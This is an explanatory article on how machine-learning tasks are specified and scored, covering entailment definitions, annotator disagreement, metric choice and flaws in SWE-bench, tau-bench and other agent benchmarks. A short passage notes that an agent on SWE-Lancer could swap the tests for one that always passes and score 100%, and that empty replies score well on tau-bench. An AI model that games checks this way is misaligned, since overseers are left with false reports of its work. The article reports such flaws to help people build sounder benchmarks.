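The revised wording changes who decides whether an inference counts as an entailment. In another item that Zaenen and colleagues disputed, the text has hippos coming "into conflict with people" and the hypothesis has a hippo attacking a human. Under the wording of Dagan and colleagues, this is an entailment if most readers draw the inference, so a survey could settle the question. Under the revised wording, the inference could be wrong even if most readers draw it.

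The last repair is to drop "most probably" from the definition. "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it almost certain that John lost, but Korman and colleagues hold that the text leaves open who won. Under the guidelines of the first challenge, annotators should answer True when an inference is very probable but not completely certain. If John bought one ticket and there is one prize, his chance of losing is 999,999 in a million, so the guidelines require True and the new definition requires False. The new definition isn't obviously better. Korman and colleagues accept another item from the challenge, in which T describes Yemen as an Arab republic and H says that its national language is Arabic. That inference is surely less certain than the inference that John lost. To accept the Yemen pair and reject the raffle, an annotator needs a sense of "justified" that the definition does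 not spell out.

Their treatment of background knowledge is more useful. Their final definition is relative to a group of readers. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO4·7H2O is green" for chemists, but not for people who never studied chemistry. The same approach would give the "BSE" and "Teen Spirit" items an answer. Nobody could list every fact that an annotator may use, but the organisers could have named the readers they had in mind, such as people who follow both farming and music news.

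### Deciding what a reader should grasp

Entailment items are only a sentence or two long, but a whole story contains many facts, so the description also has to specify which of them a system should understand. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, complain that most builders of reading tests skip this step and ask people to write questions that look hard. They compare this to training as a sprinter by doing whatever gym exercises look difficult. People also tend not to ask about what seems obvious to them, even when an application depends on it. A legal aid tool, for instance, has to get the order of events in a client's account right, even if that order is obvious to a human reader.

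Dunietz and colleagues start from the content instead. Drawing on research into how people read, they propose a "template of understanding" for stories, with four groups of questions:

- where people and things are over the course of the story
- what happens, and in what order
- how events and states cause other events
- how beliefs, desires and emotions lead characters to act

In their example, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain, barks and runs back in. A full answer to why Rover went back in includes that it was raining, that things indoors don't get rained on, and that Rover prefers to stay dry. Few question writers would think to ask about any of these.

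To test the template, the team used it to write 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a dataset of English reading exercises for Chinese school students. They arranged the questions in 98 groups, each asking for the same information in at least two ways. They tested XLNet, a leading language model of the time, which scored about 82% on RACE's own questions after training on them. On the new questions it scored 37%, where guessing would give 15% and people averaged 96%. When the team gave credit only for groups with every version right, people dropped to 93% and XLNet to 20%.

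The fall from 82% to 37% fits the claim that the old questions missed much of what a reader should grasp. But the team wrote wrong answers that borrowed words from the passage or differed only slightly from the right answer, and these could have misled the model whatever the questions were about. A fairer comparison would pair ordinary questions with equally tricky wrong answers. The test also used only two stories, and results from a 2019 model don't show what current models can do.

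The template is useful mainly as an example of a description that states its limits. Dunietz and colleagues call it a floor. It leaves out the story's message, its resemblance to other stories and most questions about counting, so someone who needs a system to find the moral of a fable can see that a high score would not help them.

### The argument that the demand defeats itself

Perhaps it is a mistake to ask for such descriptions at all. People use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write down the rule. If they could write it down, they would not need machine learning. An intensional definition is a rule, so nobody can give one for these tasks.

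The argument uses "rule" in two senses. In the premise about machine learning, a rule is a procedure for producing the right output. In an intensional definition, it is a condition that the right output meets, and one can often state the condition without having a procedure. For example, the task of factoring is this: given a whole number, return two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is the input, or report that there are none. This definition is complete, but it doesn't explain how to find the factors. For 8,051, someone who tries the prime numbers in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, while checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The difference in work between finding the factors and checking them grows very quickly as the numbers get longer.

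The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction in his work on vision, published in 1982. His computational level describes what a system computes and why, separately from the representations and algorithm it uses. For example, one can explain what addition is and why a shop needs a cash register to do it without knowing whether the machine works in binary or decimal. A task description belongs at the computational level, and a trained model is one attempt at the algorithm.

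Entailment itself shows how far apart the two can be. Logicians have long had an exact definition of the strict notion. Yet when two researchers applied a state-of-the-art system for formal proof to the first challenge's test set, MacCartney reports, it found proofs for fewer than 4% of the pairs, and a quarter of those proofs were wrong. (Many of the True pairs were not strict consequences to begin with, so no prover could have found them all.)

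Factoring is an easy case because a computer can check the answer, but a written description can also specify a task where a computer cannot. Nobody can state in terms of pixels when a sentence describes a photograph. However, task descriptions are written for people, who can apply the word "describes" without analysing it. Dunietz and colleagues rely on this when they suggest having human judges compare two systems' answers to the same question. Judges need far less guidance to recognise a good answer than annotators need to write a model answer.

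Many descriptions work only for people who already understand their key words. Where those people disagree, as they measurably do about entailment, the description leaves the answer open. It can still decide a great many other cases.

A description can also specify part of a task exactly. A *partial specification* states conditions that every correct output must meet, but that may not be sufficient. For example, a translation of an invoice must keep the amounts, and a caption must not mention a dog if there is no dog in the picture. Even such modest conditions need checking against cases. The condition that adding sentences to a text never removes an entailment holds for strict entailment, but Korman and colleagues show that it fails for the everyday notion. A passage from a children's book that ends "And the tree was happy" entails that the tree was happy, but it no longer does once the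 book's next sentence, "But not really," is added.

### Specifying a pedestrian

Safety engineers who follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, have to write down safety requirements and verify the software against them. This is laborious but possible for a brake controller. It is harder for a camera system that detects pedestrians, because the engineers first have to define what counts as a pedestrian.

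The definition "a person on foot" leaves out someone in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter and a man who has fallen in the road. "Any human figure" includes people pictured in an advertisement on a bus. Someone also has to decide how much of a person must be visible behind a parked van before a miss counts as an error. A longer definition can settle some of these cases, but no one has produced one that settles them all and that a computer could apply to an image.

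The engineers Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki proposed partial specifications for this kind of component. A requirement might be that a pedestrian is less than three metres tall, that a detected person in plain view does not vanish from one video frame to the next, or that mirroring the image mirrors the detections. Software can check each of these without a definition of a pedestrian. The height limit would catch a giant figure on a billboard but not a life-size one on a bus stop advert. A detector that reported nothing would pass all three checks, so they can only supplement a test on labelled images.

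Asking what the detector is for also helps. A car must not hit people, whether or not they are on foot, so "any person the car could hit" is a better starting point than a dictionary definition of "pedestrian". It includes the wheelchair user and the fallen man and excludes the advertisement.

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Federal investigators found that the software had variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and that it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The crash had other causes, including a safety driver who was looking at a phone. But people could recognize the woman as a pedestrian without a perfect definition of the word, and a written description could have stated beforehand that people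 also cross roads outside crosswalks.

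## Tasks with more than one right answer

A pedestrian detector has to give one answer about each figure in the road, but many tasks allow several right answers. The COCO dataset, for example, has several captions for each photograph, and all of them can be right. Other tasks depend on people's opinions. People may disagree about whether a joke is offensive, and a developer might want to know how many would take offence. A task description should therefore state how many answers an input can have and whether people's opinions decide which answers count.

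### Functions, relations and distributions

A description can set a system any of three kinds of target:

- A *function* gives each input exactly one correct output, as addition does.
- A *relation* gives each input a set of acceptable outputs, as translation does.
- A *distribution* gives, for each input, the share of some group of people who would choose each answer.

| Target | What the dataset must record for each input | How to score an output |
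|---|---|---|
| Function | The correct answer | Check that it matches |
| Relation | Every acceptable answer, or a test that recognises one | Check that it is in the set or passes the test |
| Distribution | Answers from many members of a named group | Compare the predicted shares with the recorded ones |

Many datasets store only one answer per input, even when the target is a relation that allows several. Some correct outputs then count as errors. This happened in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a system solves real programming problems and automatic tests check whether its code works. Programmers can usually fix a fault in several ways. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. According to the news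 site The Decoder, these tests required particular implementation details or checked functions that the task did not mention. The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so bad tests may explain much of the remaining 19.1%.

If the target is a distribution, a single label doesn't record how divided people were. A joke that 51 out of 100 people find offensive gets the same label as one that 98 find offensive.

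Developers can also make the opposite mistake and train or score a system against the distribution of people's answers when the task doesn't call for it. If one annotator in ten gets a sum wrong, a system that learns to match the distribution of answers will get it wrong a tenth of the time. If developers score captions by how likely people are to write them, an accurate but unusual caption earns little credit.

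Asking many people for one answer each generally does not reveal which answers they find acceptable, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Suppose 35% of raters say that a comment is toxic and 65% say that it is not. Perhaps every rater thought that only one answer was reasonable. Or perhaps 30% thought that only "no" was reasonable, while the other 70% found both answers reasonable and tossed a coin, so that half of them said "yes". A moderator who removes any comment that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. More raters would not help, because both cases produce the same proportions of answers. The problem goes away if the task has an option for every set of answers that a rater might find reasonable, such as a "maybe" that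 raters must choose whenever both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues studied language models that rate the output of other models. Developers choose these judges by how well they agree with human ratings. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that choosing by agreement with single answers could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than one chosen by agreement with sets of acceptable answers. They had no such sets from human raters, so they simulated them under a range of assumptions about how people resolve doubtful cases. The 31% is therefore an estimate of the largest loss, not the usual one.

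### One bell curve or two

Builders of entailment datasets usually treat the task as a function, with one right answer for each sentence pair. When annotators disagree, the builders take a majority vote or an average, on the assumption that the disagreement is noise around a true answer. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this assumption by having 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five entailment datasets. The raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with a mean of 39 ratings each.

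If a pair has one true answer and raters only make random errors, their ratings should form a single bell curve around it, which would be wider for a hard pair. If people understand the pair in two different ways, the ratings should form two clusters. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could combine several. They then checked which model made the ten unseen ratings more probable. Testing on unseen ratings avoids favoring the mixture only because it is more flexible, since extra curves that fit accidents in the first ratings would fit new ones badly.

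For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. Few pairs needed a third curve. In one divided pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs showed a consensus around one answer, so a single label suits most of the data. The 20% figure may also overstate how often opinion was divided, because ratings that pile up at one end of a slider form a lopsided shape. Two bell curves can fit that shape better than one even if all the raters understood the pair the same way.

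To test whether raters disagreed because they had too little context, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected ratings for pairs of words on their own, in sentences and in whole paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. "Boating" and "picnicking" on their own caused little disagreement, as most raters thought that one might or might not involve the other. When the raters saw a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that the text ruled out picnicking and a smaller group did not. Long texts are also more tiring to judge, which could make ratings more erratic, but tiredness alone should not produce separate clusters of ratings. The evidence for such clusters grew from words to sentences, but not from sentences to paragraphs.

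Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that systems should predict the full distribution of human judgements. Models at the time already gave a probability for each label, but these probabilities matched the spread of human ratings poorly. A 60% probability for "entailment" is the model's confidence in that label, not a prediction that 60% of people would choose it.

### Replacing the caption with the photograph

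A photograph contains more information than its caption, so it might settle questions that the caption leaves open. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 225 SNLI pairs labelled "neutral", meaning that the second sentence might or might not be true. The first sentence of each pair is a photo caption, so the team could replace it with the original photograph. The same five people judged both versions of a pair, the caption version first, and gave a label, a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6.

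The photographs did not reduce disagreement overall. Entropy, which is zero when everyone chooses the same label, averaged 0.47 for the captions and 0.54 for the photographs, a difference that could be due to chance. Disagreement fell on 63 pairs, rose on 85, and stayed the same on another 22 where the mix of labels changed. Riedler and colleagues therefore report that disagreement was restructured in 170 of the 225 pairs, or 75.6%. But with five annotators, one person's change of mind is enough to put a pair in this group, and some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody judged the same version twice.

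The confidence scores are better evidence that people held different views. Annotators' average confidence was about 5.4 out of 6 on pairs where all five agreed, and 4.7 to 4.8 on pairs that split them three to two. People who were guessing would presumably have been less sure. The labels also hid differences in the annotators' reasons. In 157 of the 850 cases that the team compared, an annotator gave both versions the same label but for different reasons.

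Riedler and colleagues also tested 13 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model matched the majority label less often on the photographs than on the captions. The best scores, from two different models, were 91.4% on the captions and 61.8% on the photographs. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with human disagreement, with a median of 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a similar result from other tasks, where language models generally struggled to predict how people would disagree. Larger models may do better, but for now a developer who needs a distribution of human labels should collect it from people.

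### Why annotators disagree

Disagreement is only worth preserving if it reflects what people think about the input. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that problems which look alike in the finished labels have different causes and need different remedies. Four causes matter most here:

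- **Careless work.** An annotator is tired, or labels by keyword instead of reading. Feedback, retraining or removing the annotator can help.
- **Ambiguous input.** The input lacks information that the answer depends on. An example in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) is a post with a slur that some members of the insulted group have reclaimed. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Developers can add the missing context or drop the item.
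- **Vague instruction.** In "Berlin decided", annotators might label Berlin as a place or as an organisation, and both are reasonable if the guidelines don't mention cities that stand for governments. Developers need to rewrite the guidelines.
- **Difference of view.** People understand the post and the question but have different values. Developers can choose one view for everyone to apply, or record the range.

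(Harvey and colleagues add a fifth cause, the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system that supplies labels in a study of human preferences.)

Project managers often treat all of these as careless work. Some reject the labels and refuse to pay the annotators, which doesn't make a vague instruction any clearer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were due purely to error.

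Asking the same person again after some time can help separate careless mistakes from settled views, because mistakes tend to change more from one occasion to the next. Few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found such a check in just 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers. The check can also miss a misunderstood instruction, since the person may misunderstand it the same way twice.

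It is hard to tell from the labels alone why annotators disagree. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that researchers use circular reasoning when they infer that a task is subjective because its labels vary, and then use its subjectivity to explain the variation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) has a related weakness. It found that ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to have a wrong label, but it identified those items from patterns in the same annotations, so part of the association comes from the method.

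### A failed attempt to collect data

Linguists use the term *complement coercion* for sentences that leave out an action. "I started a new book", for example, means that the speaker started reading or writing it. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (Elazar, Basmov and colleagues, 2020) describes two attempts to collect data on such sentences.

Elazar and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a sentence left out an action and, if so, which. They collected two answers for each of 200 sentences. Agreement on whether an action was missing was 0.18 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For "After he had finished his studies", one worker supplied "pursuing" or "doing" and the other supplied nothing. The sentence doesn't strictly need another verb, but adding one makes it slightly easier to understand. The researchers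 admit that "missing" is hard to explain. They had relaxed the linguists' strict definition and left the workers to decide for themselves what counted as missing.

The other attempt turned the question into an entailment task, because loose instructions had worked for entailment before. When three workers judged whether "the young man finished his case" entails that he finished pleading his case, one chose entailment, one neutral and one contradiction. The answer depends on whether the reader imagines a lawyer or a man packing a briefcase. Agreement (kappa) on 76 such pairs was 0.24, compared with 0.61 to 0.7 in earlier projects that used similar methods.

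Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because Elazar and colleagues labelled some of the pairs themselves and agreed about as poorly as the workers did. They think the main cause was that people settle on one reading of a sentence and find it hard to imagine another. They also blame the thin task definition. The workers had to say whether the two sentences described the same event and whether the second added information, but nothing prompted them to look for a second reading. Telling them to look for one might have helped, although it can't guarantee that a worker will think of the briefcase. Elazar and colleagues suggest training annotators and letting them discuss their answers, so that they hear each other's readings.

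Recording all three labels as a distribution would be a mistake here. Elazar and colleagues hold that usually only one label is correct, and in the young man example it is arguably "neutral", because the sentence allows both readings. At least two of the workers had probably overlooked a possibility, rather than weighing the same possibilities and reaching different conclusions.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

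If people really do differ in their views, developers have to decide how to handle the disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. *Prescriptive annotation* asks annotators to apply the developers' definition, even if they disagree with it. *Descriptive annotation* asks annotators for their own view. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation, which is meant to produce a function. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, which produces a distribution. In the dispute over entailment, Zaenen and colleagues leaned towards the prescriptive approach and Manning towards the descriptive one. If developers don't choose an approach, nobody can tell whether a disagreement in their dataset is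 an annotator's mistake or a real difference of opinion.

To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every annotator labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
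| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The group with the short definition agreed on 72.5% of judgements, but its kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 68%. The short definition was therefore no better than none, and these annotators seem to have relied on their own views. This suggests that a sentence may not be enough to define a contested task. However, this is one experiment on an unusually divisive subject, and a short definition may help more with a task like labelling place names. The high agreement in the last group shows that the annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines described hate speech well.

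Both approaches take a lot of work. Guidelines detailed enough to settle most cases can be very long. Those for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Descriptive annotation needs many people for each item, and they have to come from the group that the dataset is supposed to represent. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Sap and colleagues that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. The choice of group affects the result. In another study they cite, young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate social media comments as toxic. A description that asks for "the distribution of human judgements" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which group of people it means.

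### How researchers understand their own tasks

Researchers may disagree about a task before any annotator sees it. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people who work on language technology to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently their field defines eight tasks. No task got a 6 from everyone. Natural language inference and sentiment analysis seemed the least clear, with scores from 2 to 6. Translation and coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same thing) scored better.

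These scores measure how clear a task seems, so two people could each give a 6 to a task they define differently. Subramonian and colleagues chose this measure because they couldn't feasibly compare everyone's definitions. The sample also leaned heavily towards academic researchers.

The papers that introduced the benchmarks provide more direct evidence. The XSum paper says that its summarisation benchmark tests whether a model can produce novel language, while the paper for CNN/Daily Mail, another summarisation benchmark, says that it tests knowledge from outside the benchmark. A popular benchmark can also change what researchers take the task to be. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, shifted the usual idea of question answering from searching for information to reading comprehension.

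Disagreements about a task differ from disagreements about how well a benchmark measures it. Someone who thinks of inference as a distribution of judgements across readers will object to SNLI's single labels however carefully its builders chose them, because the objection is to the task. By contrast, respondents thought translation was a fairly well-defined task with poor metrics.

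## How the metric changes the task

Developers build systems to score well, so the metric affects which outputs a system learns to produce. Two benchmarks with the same inputs and reference answers define different tasks if different outputs score best on them. People can, however, agree on what translation is and still dislike the metrics for it.

### The best forecast depends on the score

Suppose a weather station has recorded five days with similar conditions, and the rainfall on those days was 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 millimetres. The task is to give a single number as the forecast for all five. One common metric is squared error, the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. Another is absolute error, the size of the gap. For a forecast x between 0 and 10, the totals over the five days are

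squared error: 4x² + (10 − x)²

absolute error: 4x + (10 − x) = 10 + 3x

The squared error is smallest at x = 2, where it is 80, compared with 100 at x = 0. The absolute error is smallest at x = 0, where it is 10, compared with 16 at x = 2. The best forecast is therefore the mean of the outcomes (2) under squared error and the median (0) under absolute error. In general, the mean minimizes squared error and the median minimizes absolute error.

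Either number could be right, depending on what the forecast is for. A reservoir manager needs the mean, because five forecasts of 2 millimetres add up to the 10 millimetres that fell. Someone who wants to know what a typical day is like needs the median.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how serious the problem can be when nobody specifies which is wanted. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. The statistician knew the process behind the prices and forecast its true mean each day. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. Lower scores are better.

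| Average error | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |
| Absolute | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| Absolute, divided by the outcome | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 |
| Absolute, divided by the forecast | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error because it is the only metric here that forecasting the mean minimizes. Gneiting then added a forecaster who had the same knowledge but adjusted the forecast to suit each metric. For absolute error, this forecaster gave the median, which was a little under half the mean. This forecaster came first on three metrics and tied with the statistician on squared error.

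Gneiting concludes that a request for a point forecast is incomplete unless it specifies either the scoring rule or the target quantity, such as the mean. If it specifies the quantity, the scoring rule has to be one that this quantity minimises. No such rule exists for some quantities, such as conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that is roughly the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

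The choice of metric also matters outside simulations. In three of four business surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used the absolute error divided by the outcome. For positive quantities such as sales, this measure limits the error of a forecast that is too low to 100% but sets no limit for one that is too high. A firm that rewards its forecasters by this measure therefore gives them an incentive to forecast low.

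### A detector that never fires

Accuracy can also favor a useless model when every answer is yes or no. Suppose a camera on a train photographs 10,000 sections of track, of which 50 are cracked. A detector that never reports a crack is right about 9,950 sections, so its accuracy is 99.5%. Another detector finds 45 of the 50 cracks but raises 150 false alarms. It makes 155 errors, so its accuracy is lower, at 98.45%.

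*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) lists what each common metric leaves out. Accuracy counts a missed crack and a false alarm as equally bad. Recall, the share of real cracks that the detector finds, is 0% for the silent detector and 90% for the second one. It doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that reports a crack in every section would score 100%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 23% for the second detector, but it doesn't count missed cracks. Hutchinson and colleagues found that most of the common metrics in 200 papers from leading language and vision conferences were fairly insensitive to the type of error.

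The railway has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed crack. If that number is c, the silent detector's errors are as bad as 50c false alarms, and the second detector's are as bad as 5c + 150. The second detector is better when c is above about 3.3.

The choice of metric changes what the detector should do with a single photograph. Suppose it puts the probability of a crack at 10%. To maximise accuracy, it should report no crack, since that is probably correct. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, reporting no crack has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, while raising the alarm has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it should raise the alarm. The photographs and labels are the same in both cases. "Find the cracked sections" doesn't specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so the description needs to include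 this before anyone can choose a metric from it.

### Which answers count as the same

When answers are in words or code, the metric also determines which outputs count as equivalent to the reference answer. Each of the usual methods accepts a different set of outputs.

| Method | What counts as correct | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The same text as the reference | It rejects "twelve" when the reference is "12" |
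| Substring match | Any text that contains the reference | It accepts "not Paris", or a list of every capital |
| State match | Any actions that leave the same final state | It may accept doing nothing |
| Tests | Any program that gives the expected results on the tests | Other inputs go unchecked |
| Human or model judge | Any answer that the judge accepts | The judge may be inconsistent or easy to fool |

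Giving a blank more credit than a wrong answer also changes the best output. Suppose a system has no information about the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, and a correct answer scores 1. If wrong answers and blanks both score 0, the system should guess, because guessing scores 0.25 on average. If a wrong answer scores −1 and a blank still scores 0, the system should leave the question blank, because guessing scores −0.5 on average.

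These details can have large effects on benchmarks for *agents*, systems that work through a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for building such benchmarks, much of which concerns two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the metric indicates success if and only if the agent has done the task. Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

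One of the ten was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In the airline part, 38% of the tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The metric counts these as solved if the booking database is unchanged at the end, whether the agent refused the request because of the ticket rules or ignored the customer. An agent that returns empty replies therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o.

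Errors in a benchmark can make scores too high or too low. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can break into websites, counted one kind of attack as successful if the word "SLEEP" appeared in a database log, even if the command had not run. This made scores about 32.5 percentage points too high. In the web browser section of OSWorld, 13 of 46 problems had stopped working because the websites had changed, and a leading agent scored 28 points too low.

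Some of these figures show the most that a flaw could add to a score. An agent that tries to help the airline's customers won't get the full 38% by accident. But it could get some of it from cases where its reasons for not acting were wrong, and its score doesn't show how much.

### Fixing an issue and passing the tests

Software repair has a simple description but a complicated metric. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The description amounts to "fix this issue", where an *issue* is a bug report or a request for a change. The system receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and returns a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.

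The metric uses two sets of tests that the system does not see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set, called regression tests, passes before and after the fix and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test. Developers wrote the first set to check one particular fix, so other good fixes may fail them.

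In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems. It had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many faults remained, as OpenAI found in the audit described earlier, which covered 138 of the 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sorts the faults into types:

- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5% of the audited problems).** These insist on details of the original fix. One issue asks a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.
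- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%).** These check for things that nobody asked the system to do. One original fix resolved three issues with the same mathematical function. The problem describes only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three.

(A further 5.1% had other faults.)

Such tests can turn a programming problem into a memory test. A model is unlikely to choose the name `get_annotation` unless the original fix was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

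These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark because the audited problems were not a representative sample, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed. That now looks too low, since the faulty problems from the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

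### Tests that let bad patches through

The tests can also be too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches that had passed. Wu and colleagues report that 68 of them failed when the researchers ran all the tests written by the projects' developers, not just the benchmark's selection. The researchers also generated new tests to look for differences from the original fix, and these flagged 260 patches. They inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. An issue a few paragraphs long doesn't cover everything a program might do, so a patch can differ from the original fix without anyone being able to tell which is correct.

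Some errors came from the program that reads the test results. *UTBoost* (2025) repaired that program for SWE-bench Verified and added new tests to the benchmark. It found 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted, and correcting the scores changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write incorrect patches that passed the existing tests, and then added tests to catch them. The top 30 systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

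Stronger tests can bring back the opposite problem, rejecting correct patches. When Yu and colleagues checked their additions, they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 problems depended on details of the original fix. They corrected or removed these tests before calculating the results above. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one case, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a database password to text, which matters only if the password is stored as something else, such as a number. In Yu and colleagues' summary, the issue is a request to change how the program passes on the password, with no mention of numeric passwords. A careful programmer might well handle them, but whether "fix this issue" includes doing so depends on how much one expects the programmer to infer.

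### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into its code, apply another standard. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares their decisions with the test results. METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

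The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. This time, they accepted only about 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for the strictness and inconsistency of the reviews, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

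Maintainers rejected some of the patches for failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, and others for being verbose or not following the project's standards. Poor style is a good reason to reject a patch, but it doesn't show that the tests gave the wrong result on whether the patch fixed the issue. "Fix this issue" and "write a change that we would accept" are different tasks, and a developer who wants the second should say so in the description.

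The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may have changed since then.

The maintainers also reviewed a small number of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which checked whether a problem's tests could reject a good patch, while METR checked whether they had rejected one. Unfair tests can still be right to reject a model's patch if the patch is bad.

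### Where these benchmarks stand

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. Over eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. In one, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

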